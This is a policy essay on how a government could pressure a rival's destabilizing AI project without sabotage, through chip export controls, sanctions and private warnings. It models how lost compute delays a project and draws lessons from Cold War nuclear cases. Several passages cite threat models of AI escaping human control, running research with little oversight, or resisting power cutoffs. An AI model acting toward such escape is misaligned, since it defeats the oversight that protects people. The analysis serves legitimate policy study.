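# Coercive measures short of sabotage against a destabilizing AI project

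## The measures between spying and sabotage

A government that fears a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project can act against it without hacking or bombing anything. It can warn the rival in private or publish what its intelligence services have found. It can blacklist companies, stop sales of chips and power equipment, close off rented computing power, press third countries to do the same, and restrict the flow of money. Governments have used such measures against nuclear and missile programmes for decades, and the United States has used several against Chinese technology companies since the late 2010s. There is much less evidence on how they would work against an AI project that another state regards as a danger to its survival, partly because strategists writing about that case have focused on sabotage.

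A destabilizing AI project is one that a rival state believes could give its owner lasting dominance or escape human control. The state that applies pressure is the sender, and the state or company under pressure is the target. The United States is the usual sender in the recent evidence, but the same reasoning applies if China is the sender and the project is American.

### Why a rival's project could look like a threat to survival

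The best-known statement of the case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival has reason to fear superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not its owner keeps control of it. The owner could use it to dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all, including allies.

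In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how AI could give a state military dominance. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Promises of peaceful use would not help much, since Russia, for example, would be unlikely to trust its security to an American assurance. Both dangers arise from what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development fully autonomously and design their successors with very little human oversight. They write that, in most projections, this process would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

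Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that anyone could gain so large a lead, because they think the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months could become decisive once one side's AI systems do the research.

Chinese authorities have voiced parts of this fear. A safety framework issued under China's cyberspace regulator in September 2024 did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. His essay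 listed six principal risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report, links the new alarm to the hacking ability of leading models, a more immediate worry than superintelligence.

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, expresses the fear of dominance most plainly. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes him: "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao is not an official, however, and the officials stop short of calling any particular American project a threat to China's survival.

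### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state which did reach that conclusion would act on it. They call the resulting arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals meet any aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and the expectation of sabotage discourages the bid. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM the rival disables the project before its owner can finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat can therefore deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

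They think the threat is workable because a leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily, and because security at most laboratories is lax. But Wildeford rejects the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, finds the scheme's red lines unclear and hard to monitor.

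Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend an escalation ladder, a ranking of possible actions from mild to severe, to make such a confrontation less chaotic. Their example starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage of the project, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. MIRI points out that a ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each step. It also suits a sender that does not know how much force it will need and has to try the milder steps to find out.

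This ladder has no steps between espionage and covert sabotage, such as protest, publication of evidence or sanctions. The same paper discusses export controls at some length, but in a separate part on nonproliferation, where their purpose is to keep advanced chips away from rogue actors such as terrorists. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a similar world called "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries slow one another's AI development by sabotage or the threat of it. They leave open which methods states might use and whether those methods would prompt further escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to describing an intermediate measure. They write that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years", but they present this as another way a project is vulnerable to sabotage, alongside air strikes and theft.

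Large states expect their rivals to spy on them and usually put up with it, but sabotage destroys property and invites retaliation in kind. A state that has prepared only these two courses must either keep watching or attack, and it may have to choose on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, in which years of sanctions and negotiation came before the air strikes of 2025.

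### The vocabulary of coercion

Coercion is the use of threats or penalties to change what another actor chooses to do. For example, a government coerces a foreign laboratory if it threatens to stop selling it chips unless inspectors may visit the laboratory's largest data centre. Seizing the chips in transit without demanding anything is not coercion, because it leaves the laboratory no choice to make.

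Deterrence is the use of threats to prevent an act. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is the use of threats to stop or reverse an act already under way. "If you hand your research over to AI systems, we will cut off your chips" is a deterrent threat; "shut down the automated research you began in March, or we will cut off your chips" is a compellent threat. Strategists generally expect compellence to be harder because the target must give up something it already has, often in full view. With AI, a sender can easily move from deterrence to compellence by accident. The help that AI systems give AI researchers grows smoothly, as MIRI notes, so a sender that waits for proof of a violation may have to compel the target to stop what it had hoped to deter.

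A threat in either form must be credible. MIRI divides credibility into capability, the means to carry out the threat, and will, the resolve to do so despite the harm to oneself. The threatened harm must also outweigh what the target expects to gain.

Senders can coerce a project's owner through denial or punishment. Denial makes the project harder to complete, as when a government refuses to sell a laboratory the chips for its next training run. Punishment harms the owner for pursuing the project, even if the project succeeds. A tariff on the target country's cars would be punishment, because it would not impede the training run. Deterrence scholars often regard denial as steadier and less likely to escalate, according to MIRI, but it may be too weak unless it makes failure almost certain. A state that believes it is competing for lasting dominance might accept a delay and carry on.

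A costly signal is an act that a bluffing sender would be less willing to take. If a government bars its own chipmakers from a market worth billions of dollars to them, the lost sales give the target some reason to believe that the government's concern is genuine, which a diplomatic note alone would not. Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. A president who declares on television that the country will not tolerate a fully automated AI laboratory abroad, and does nothing when one opens, loses support among voters.

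### What a project needs and which measures reach it

A frontier project, one at the leading edge of AI capability, needs chips, data centres, electricity, money and staff. Many also use other firms' models. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, costs far more than staff or data. This helps explain why governments have targeted chips first.

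| Input | Measures that reach it |
|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; blacklisting of buyers |
| Data centres | Limits on remote access; pressure on host countries |
| Electricity | Controls on transformers, turbines and other power equipment |
| Money | Financial sanctions; limits on investment |
| Staff | Visa rules; bans on the sender's citizens working for the target |
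| Other firms' models | Account closures and other barriers to distillation |
| None | Private warnings; publication of intelligence |

Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, without importing them. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can give a laboratory short of compute some of the capabilities a rival paid to develop.

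Some measures restrict several inputs at once. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive items under US export rules. Being listed can cut a laboratory off from chips, software and spare parts. Secondary sanctions penalize third parties that deal with a sanctioned target, which extends a financial measure to banks and suppliers in countries that never agreed to it.

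Electricity may be among the hardest inputs to remove, although it looks like the simplest. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even within the United States, American officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator. In two recent events, on-site backup kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. A foreign government has no lawful way to cut the power, so short of sabotage it can only withhold the equipment that a new site would need.

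Private warnings and coercive disclosure, which means publishing intelligence to pressure the party it exposes, leave the laboratory's chips, power supply and engineers in place. Both work only by influencing the decisions of the target's leaders. A warning tells them that the sender knows about the project and objects to it, while disclosure brings publicity that can make the project harder to continue. A warning can also state what the target would have to stop, which a chip ban cannot do by itself.

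### Delay and signal

Each of these measures raises the questions of how long it would delay the project and what the target would learn from it about the sender's willingness to go further.

Delay has value if the sender can use the time, for instance to negotiate inspections or to catch up. How much delay is enough depends on the pace of the project. Against an intelligence recursion that needs a year or more, losing several months of hardware supply could matter a great deal, while losing a few weeks would probably change little. Hendrycks and Khoja's "months or years" is an assertion about the fragility of supply chains, without a worked estimate. Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and progress slowed but did not stop. A handful of games is weak evidence, but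 it suggests that economic measures could be comparable to the steps above them on the ladder even if they don't halt a project.

Hendrycks and Khoja want early measures to signal the sender's growing discomfort and readiness to escalate. A measure that delays a project need not send that signal. A quiet refusal of export licences might set a project back by months while its leaders blame ordinary trade rivalry. A public ultimatum would make the message clear to them without delaying the project.

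American export controls on China provide the most evidence on these measures, but they are an imperfect example of coercion against a destabilizing AI project. The Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, more than two years before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, and justified them chiefly by China's military use of the technology. The controls predate any demand that China stop a particular AI project. In April 2025, MIRI asked why the world had not yet seen threats or sabotage "beyond export controls" to stop AI progress. This counted the controls as an early instance of such efforts, which their stated purpose does not really support.

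The 2026 calls for a slowdown were not such a demand. American AI executives made them and addressed them to companies, according to *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026), a news item relayed by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Chinese leaders rejected the calls. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed instead that the two countries develop and govern AI jointly, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The controls are therefore useful evidence of how much losing an input slows a laboratory, but much weaker evidence of whether a government would halt a project to get that input back, since Washington has not offered Beijing that bargain.

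## How losing an input delays an AI project

A laboratory that loses some of its chips can still reach the same goal, but later. The delay is shorter if the laboratory was improving quickly before the loss, because it will also make up lost ground quickly. A short formula gives a first estimate of the delay caused by any measure that takes away computing power.

### A formula for delay

Researchers often describe an AI project's resources as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a laboratory gets from each unit of physical compute. If a better training method lets the laboratory reach the same capability with a third of the physical compute, its algorithmic efficiency triples, and so does the effective compute of the chips it already owns.

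Suppose that both factors grow steadily, compute at a rate c and algorithmic efficiency at a rate a, so that effective compute grows at c + a. These rates are natural logarithms: a quantity that grows fourfold in a year has a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39. Now suppose that the sender cuts the project's compute to a fraction f of its former level, after which growth resumes at the old pace. The project has to grow by a factor of 1/f to get back to where it was, and the time this takes is the delay:

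delay = ln(1/f) / (c + a)

The delay is the same whatever the project's goal, since the project follows its old path from a later start.

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. Halving the project's compute then delays it by ln 2 / ln 12 of a year, or a little over three months, and a tenfold cut delays it by about 11 months. Each further halving adds only the same delay again, so a sender who wants a full year of delay must remove eleven-twelfths of the target's compute.

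A sender can also stop compute from growing without removing any of it. All further gains in effective compute must then come from algorithmic efficiency. At the same illustrative rates, a hundredfold gain would take about 4.2 years instead of 1.9.

### Current growth rates

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, estimates that it grows roughly two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same capability with less compute and finds a median gain of about tenfold a year, but individual comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The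 least understood driver of AI progress* surveys such estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Part of that gain probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

The table applies the formula to fivefold growth in compute and several of these rates for algorithms.

| Yearly growth (compute, algorithms) | Delay from halving compute | Delay from a tenfold cut | Time to a hundredfold gain | The same with compute frozen |
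|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×, 3× (illustrative) | 3.3 months | 11 months | 1.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 5×, 2× | 3.6 months | 12 months | 2.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 5×, 3× | 3.1 months | 10 months | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 5×, 10× | 2.1 months | 7 months | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 5×, 50× | 1.5 months | 5 months | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |

The uncertainty about algorithms makes only a modest difference to a one-off cut. Across the whole range of estimates, halving a project's compute delays it by between six weeks and four months. The uncertainty matters far more for a freeze, which could delay a hundredfold gain by anywhere from about four months to more than four and a half years. A government that bans chip exports is therefore relying on an estimate that specialists cannot narrow to within a factor of ten.

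### Chips in use and chips on order

A one-off cut takes away chips that a project already has running, as when a foreign cloud company closes the project's account. An export ban instead stops the flow of new chips. Every installed chip still works the day after the ban, but the project gradually falls behind as the chips it was expecting fail to arrive.

At the illustrative rates, a complete, year-long halt to new chips leaves the project with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. This delays the project by just under seven months, according to the formula. The delay is shorter than the halt because algorithms keep improving.

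Access to new AI chips matters because recently bought chips provide most of a country's AI computing power when purchases grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a country's purchases followed that trend and its old chips stayed in service, about 60 percent of its computing power would be less than a year old. A year-long ban on chip sales to that country would therefore deprive it of most of the computing power it expected to have by the end of the year, though it would keep what it already had.

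This is why a ban does little to delay a project that is close to its goal. At the illustrative rates, a laboratory that needs only a fifth more effective compute would get there in two months instead of one. If it already has the chips for its final training run, the ban does not delay that run at all. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. So a project that has its chips in place may need no more deliveries for most of a year, and the sender is unlikely to know exactly how close the project is to its goal. A public threat to cut off chips later could even make matters worse by giving the target time to stockpile.

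### When better algorithms also need chips

The formula underestimates the delay because it assumes that algorithmic progress continues at the same pace however few chips a laboratory has. A laboratory short of chips also finds improvements more slowly, because researchers have to test their ideas, and many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume an extreme case, in which the compute a laboratory spends on experiments is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress. In that case, if the growth of compute halves, the growth of capability halves too.

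In their model, a laboratory that loses half of its chips has half as much compute for experiments as well as for training, so its algorithms also fall behind schedule over the following months. It returns to its old path only once its compute has doubled again. The delay formula therefore becomes ln(1/f) / c, which does not depend on the disputed growth rate of algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year, halving it would delay the project by about five months, and a tenfold cut would delay it by about 17. A one-year halt to new chips would eventually cause a delay of a full year.

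The same model suggests that a lasting slowdown in compute growth can delay AI progress more than a sudden loss. Whitfill and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They measured capability by how long a human professional would need to do the software tasks that AI can complete. In the model, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 rather than 2029, and the delay is seven years for AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The figures are illustrative and predate the recent acceleration in AI research.

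It is unclear how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. One was the transformer, the design behind current language models. In the experiments, it was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A laboratory that has to train smaller models would therefore also lose part of the benefit of its best methods. However, the researchers worked with tiny models and extrapolated over five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real ones. Epoch AI also points to a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The true delay most likely falls between the estimates from the two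 formulas, which are about two and five months for a halving of compute if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

### How a target can make up for lost chips

Both formulas concern the compute of one project, but a sender usually acts against a company's suppliers or a whole country. The target's government can protect a favoured project by giving it chips that would have gone to other users.

A laboratory that loses some of its compute has a lot of room to replace it. OpenAI's research, training and services together used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A laboratory's share of its own country's compute would be higher, but still well short of all of it. A laboratory also uses much of its compute to serve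 customers, and could move some of those chips to research.

Suppose a project uses 20 percent of its country's AI chips and foreign measures remove half of the country's total. If the government then assigns the project 60 percent of the remaining chips, the project ends up with 50 percent more chips than before. In the formula, f is greater than 1 and the delay is negative. The sender would have to remove more than four-fifths of the country's chips to be sure of leaving the project worse off.

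Concentrating a country's existing chips in one project takes computing power away from banks, hospitals and rival laboratories. The chips may also be spread across many buildings, which makes them harder to use for a single training run. And the government can do this only once, because after the project has every available chip, its growth again depends on new ones. But a state that believes its survival is at stake might accept these drawbacks for a year or two. A measure that badly hurts a country's AI industry may therefore barely delay the project that prompted it.

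A target can also make up for lost chips with other people's ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that a laboratory with little compute can keep pace by developing better methods itself, copying those of the leaders, or distilling their models. It gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its parent's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. But copying mainly helps a laboratory catch up. A project that leads the world has nobody ahead of it to copy, so losing chips should delay it more than it would delay a follower. This matters because the project a rival fears most is likely to be a leader, whereas most of the evidence from US controls concerns Chinese laboratories that have been behind.

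### AI systems that speed up AI research

The growth rates in these formulas come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. The best public evidence that this has changed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

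The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the central estimate is right, a one-off cut causes half the delay it used to. At the illustrative rates, halving a project's compute would delay it by less than two months, and a tenfold cut would delay it by between five and six. The delay from a freeze shrinks even more. Compute is growing no faster than before, so the whole acceleration must come from algorithmic progress, which has to more than double its pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) puts the increase at about 2.5 to 3 times. In the illustrative case, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 36-fold a year instead of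 threefold. Freezing compute would then delay a hundredfold gain by only about four months, compared with more than two years at the old pace.

That calculation again assumes that algorithms can keep improving at the same rate without more chips, which is the point in dispute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that fully automated research could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even with fixed computing power. It accepts that long training runs and limited compute for experiments would slow the process, but predicts that better algorithms will let both training runs and experiments use less compute and finish faster.

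Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives chips a larger role. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself. He uses a model from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, halving research compute while labour stays the same would slow software progress by about 27 percent, and a tenfold cut would slow it by about 65 percent.

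Losing chips would probably reduce a project's labour too, however, because AI systems that do research run on chips. If AI systems did essentially all the work, halving a laboratory's chips would halve both its labour and its experiments, and the model implies that software progress would run at half speed. Automation therefore makes a project less dependent on its human staff but more dependent on its stock of chips. A sender that can reach that stock gains leverage as research becomes automated, but if a sender can only stop new deliveries, the project may finish before the shortage matters.

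Faster AI progress matters less to a sender who wants to catch up than to one who wants time to negotiate. Cutting a project's compute tenfold leaves it with a tenth of the effective compute it would have had, whatever the pace of progress, but a faster pace leaves fewer months for talks.

### How soon each measure takes effect

A measure delays a project only if it affects the project before the project finishes. Suppose that a project needs a hundredfold gain, which takes 1.9 years at the illustrative rates. If the flow of new chips stops after six months, the project finishes about 1.7 years late. If the flow stops after 18 months, the delay is only about five months, and if it stops after two years, there is no delay because the project has already finished. At the doubled pace of research, the same project would finish in about 11 months, and stopping the flow after six months would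 delay it by only two months.

Which of these cases applies depends on lead times. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, so withholding equipment for a site the target has not yet begun will affect its compute roughly two years later. If a site needs only its last transformers, the effect could come much sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that developers once needed only to rent a little compute but now have to arrange new data centres and more chip production. The times in the table below are rough inferences from lead times like these.

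| Measure | Effect in the model | Time before the project feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rented computing power | Removes chips in use | Days or weeks after the order |
| Blocking access to rivals' models | Slows gains in efficiency | Days or weeks, until the target finds another route |
| Banning chip sales or blacklisting the buyer | Stops additions | Months, once chips already delivered are in service |
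| Withholding power equipment | Stops or delays new sites | Months for a nearly finished site, about two years for a new one |
| Banning chipmaking equipment | Limits the target's own chip production | Years |
| Financial sanctions | Slows purchases of every input | When cash and existing contracts run out |
| Private warning or disclosure | None, unless the target's leaders change course | No fixed time |

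Hendrycks and Khoja allow months to years for an intelligence recursion, and some recent forecasts fall at the short end of that range. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Every measure in the table could matter on a timetable of several years, but if there is only one year, controls on chipmaking equipment and on power for new sites would come too late, and a chip ban would have to start almost immediately.

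In the last few months of a project, only the loss of chips already in use is likely to cause much delay. Short of sabotage, a sender can cause that loss quickly only if the project rents computing power from companies that the sender, or a cooperative third country, can control. A laboratory that runs its own chips in its own buildings, in a country that supports it, is not vulnerable in this way.

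## Private warnings and what they should demand

A private warning can delay a project only by persuading its leaders, but an envoy can deliver one within days of an intelligence report, and the sender can later drop the matter without embarrassment.

Governments send private warnings through ambassadors, intelligence chiefs or letters between leaders. An ambassador can go back to the same officials repeatedly, while an intelligence chief can show them how much the sender already knows. A useful warning states the demand and what will happen if the target refuses or agrees.

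Secrecy helps because it lets the target comply without public humiliation. A government that postpones a training run after a private warning can blame technical problems, but the same decision would look like surrender if a foreign president had demanded it on television.

### Public and private threats

Political scientists disagree about how much secrecy weakens a threat. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation continues. A bluffing leader therefore has reason to back down early, and one who stays in reveals a real willingness to fight. A leader can back down from a private threat without incurring these costs, so the target has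 less reason to believe it.

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) gives the target a domestic audience too. In the model, a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be just as effective, because secrecy protects the target's leader from political punishment for giving in. As an invented example, suppose the leader would lose 40 units by abandoning a project and 100 if the threatened penalty were imposed. If a private threat has a 50 percent chance of being genuine, the expected loss from defying it is 50, so the leader gives in. A public threat might raise the chance to 90 percent and the expected loss to 90. But if giving in publicly adds 60 units of political damage, the leader would lose 100 by complying, and so defies the threat.

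Private threats can also carry risks for the sender. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager argues that a threat can damage relations well beyond the issue in dispute. A government that cares only mildly about a rival's AI project may not want to risk the rival's cooperation on trade, so a threat gives the rival some evidence that the government's concern is serious.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents. State Department telegrams recorded what Soviet officials said in private, and translated broadcasts and press releases recorded what they said in public. White House papers showed how seriously American leaders took these statements. The researchers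 hand-labelled a sample of passages for whether they expressed a Soviet willingness to use force, or a perception of it, and trained a statistical model to label the rest. They also found 91 hostile acts in newspaper reports, most of which involved detaining or halting military convoys.

Katagiri and Min then compared these records week by week. In the preprint, they estimate that one extra hostile act immediately raised the number of White House documents expressing worry by roughly 5 percent of its average. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 2 to 3 percent, and a public one by about 1 percent, too little to distinguish from no effect. Katagiri and Min suggest that public statements are harder to interpret because they are meant for several audiences at once. In October 1973, for instance, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show resolve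 to Moscow, but many Soviet leaders concluded that it wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

These findings concern what the White House believed and do not show that private threats made it give way. The threats also came from a dictatorship, where audience costs may have been low anyway. A survey experiment with American citizens, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), found public threats slightly more effective than private ones, though its participants were judging a hypothetical crisis.

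Actions have a stronger effect than words, and for a sender worried about an AI project, that may matter more than whether a warning is public or private. A warning would probably carry more weight if the target's leaders also noticed a small, deliberate step in the same week, such as delaying a batch of chip licences.

### South Korea, 1974 to 1976

The American effort to stop South Korea's nuclear weapons programme shows how much preparation a successful private warning can take. President Park Chung-hee began the programme in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in his country. By late 1974, US intelligence had learned that his government was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Such a plant extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in a bomb.

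*The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) follows the campaign through declassified cables. In March 1975 the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that it wanted to discourage the programme and keep sensitive technology out of the country. Ambassador Richard Sneider recommended a "direct, early, and firm" approach. Washington first consulted the other suppliers. A French official said France would not object to a cancellation if the French company recovered its termination costs. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, had pressed Park to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he did in April.

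Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff described the proposed message in a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. The embassy would ask Seoul to give up the reprocessing plant and point out that going ahead could jeopardize American nuclear assistance, particularly a pending loan for a power reactor. It would also offer some support in return.

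Seoul refused at first. On 8 September 1975 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, told Sneider that the plant was only for study and research, and that Japan was doing the same. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador called this "devastating" and acknowledged that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted.

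American officials also proposed a more specific threat in a memorandum released by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. They recommended warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in reactor credits if it went ahead. Sneider had earlier called for firmness, but he wrote in one cable that he was reluctant to force a major confrontation with Park and would rather explore a compromise.

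Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Secrecy probably made this easier. Seoul had always described the plant as a research facility, so it could cancel the purchase without admitting that it had wanted a bomb.

Washington's strongest leverage was its military protection, but it was also the hardest to use. Park said in a June 1975 interview, quoted in *Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, that his country would have to develop its own weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. Threatening to abandon him would have given him more reason to want a bomb. Threatening the reactor loan was safer, because losing it would hurt South Korea without making it feel less secure.

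### Taiwan, 1976 to 1988

Taiwan also gave way to private pressure, but Washington had to apply it repeatedly. American officials secretly pressed Premier Chiang Ching-kuo in 1976, 1977 and 1978 to stop activities such as attempts to buy reprocessing technology (Burr 2007). Chiang promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not develop reprocessing facilities, according to Liao's *The position of Taiwan's military not to develop nuclear weapons stays* (2016). Even so, American officials were unsure whether Taiwan had given up the suspect work, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

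Taiwan continued to work on a nuclear bomb in the 1980s. The United States learned about the work from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer in the project and a CIA informant. He defected to the United States in January 1988, and American pressure then led Taiwan to close the programme, as Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*.

Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and for fuel for its nuclear power stations, so it could not easily defy a direct demand. But it could still break its promises in secret. Chiang's pledge was useful only as far as Washington could check it, and that eventually required a source inside the project.

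### Burns in Moscow, November 2021

In early November 2021 President Joe Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn Russia against invading Ukraine. Burns met senior security officials and spoke with President Vladimir Putin by telephone. He told them that the United States knew what Russia was preparing and that an invasion would have serious consequences, including severe economic sanctions. Burns later recalled that Putin and his advisers were unmoved, and that he left Moscow more troubled than when he arrived. The United States released some of its intelligence over the following months, but Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

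Burns was a former ambassador to Moscow and his message was clear, so poor delivery does not explain the failure. But Russia did not rely on American protection or loans, and its leaders had prepared for sanctions. Most of the threatened penalties would also have come after an invasion that Putin seems to have expected to win quickly. In South Korea, by contrast, Washington could help block the purchase itself because France and Canada were cooperating.

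Three cases are too few to show how often private pressure works, and statistical studies of nuclear sanctions cover more. A warning about AI between Washington and Beijing would resemble the one to Moscow more than the one to Seoul, because neither government protects the other and each has reason to fear falling behind if it complies. The sender's leverage would have to come from things the project still needs, such as chips or access to foreign data centres. A sender that has already cut these off has less to threaten with, though it can still offer to restore them.

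### What a warning about AI could demand

The demand on South Korea was simply to cancel one contract for one plant. It is less obvious what a warning about AI should demand. A sender could ask the target to limit the size of its training runs, stop automating AI research, or admit inspectors.

| Demand | How the sender could check compliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Monitor chip purchases, data centres and power use | Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute |
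| Halt to automated AI research | Find informants or gain access to internal records | AI assistance shades gradually into automation |
| Inspection | Send inspectors and see whether they get in | Does not slow the project by itself |

A cap is easy to state because it is a number, but it becomes less restrictive over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run at the cap two years from now will achieve as much as a run nine times larger would today. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training, as MIRI notes. The sender would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, and the target might see each reduction as a new demand.

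A demand to halt automated research would address the sender's fear more directly. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival had a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation on their own. But a laboratory could keep a few people to approve each step and claim that its research was not fully autonomous. AI already appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic, so the demand would need to specify how much automation is too much.

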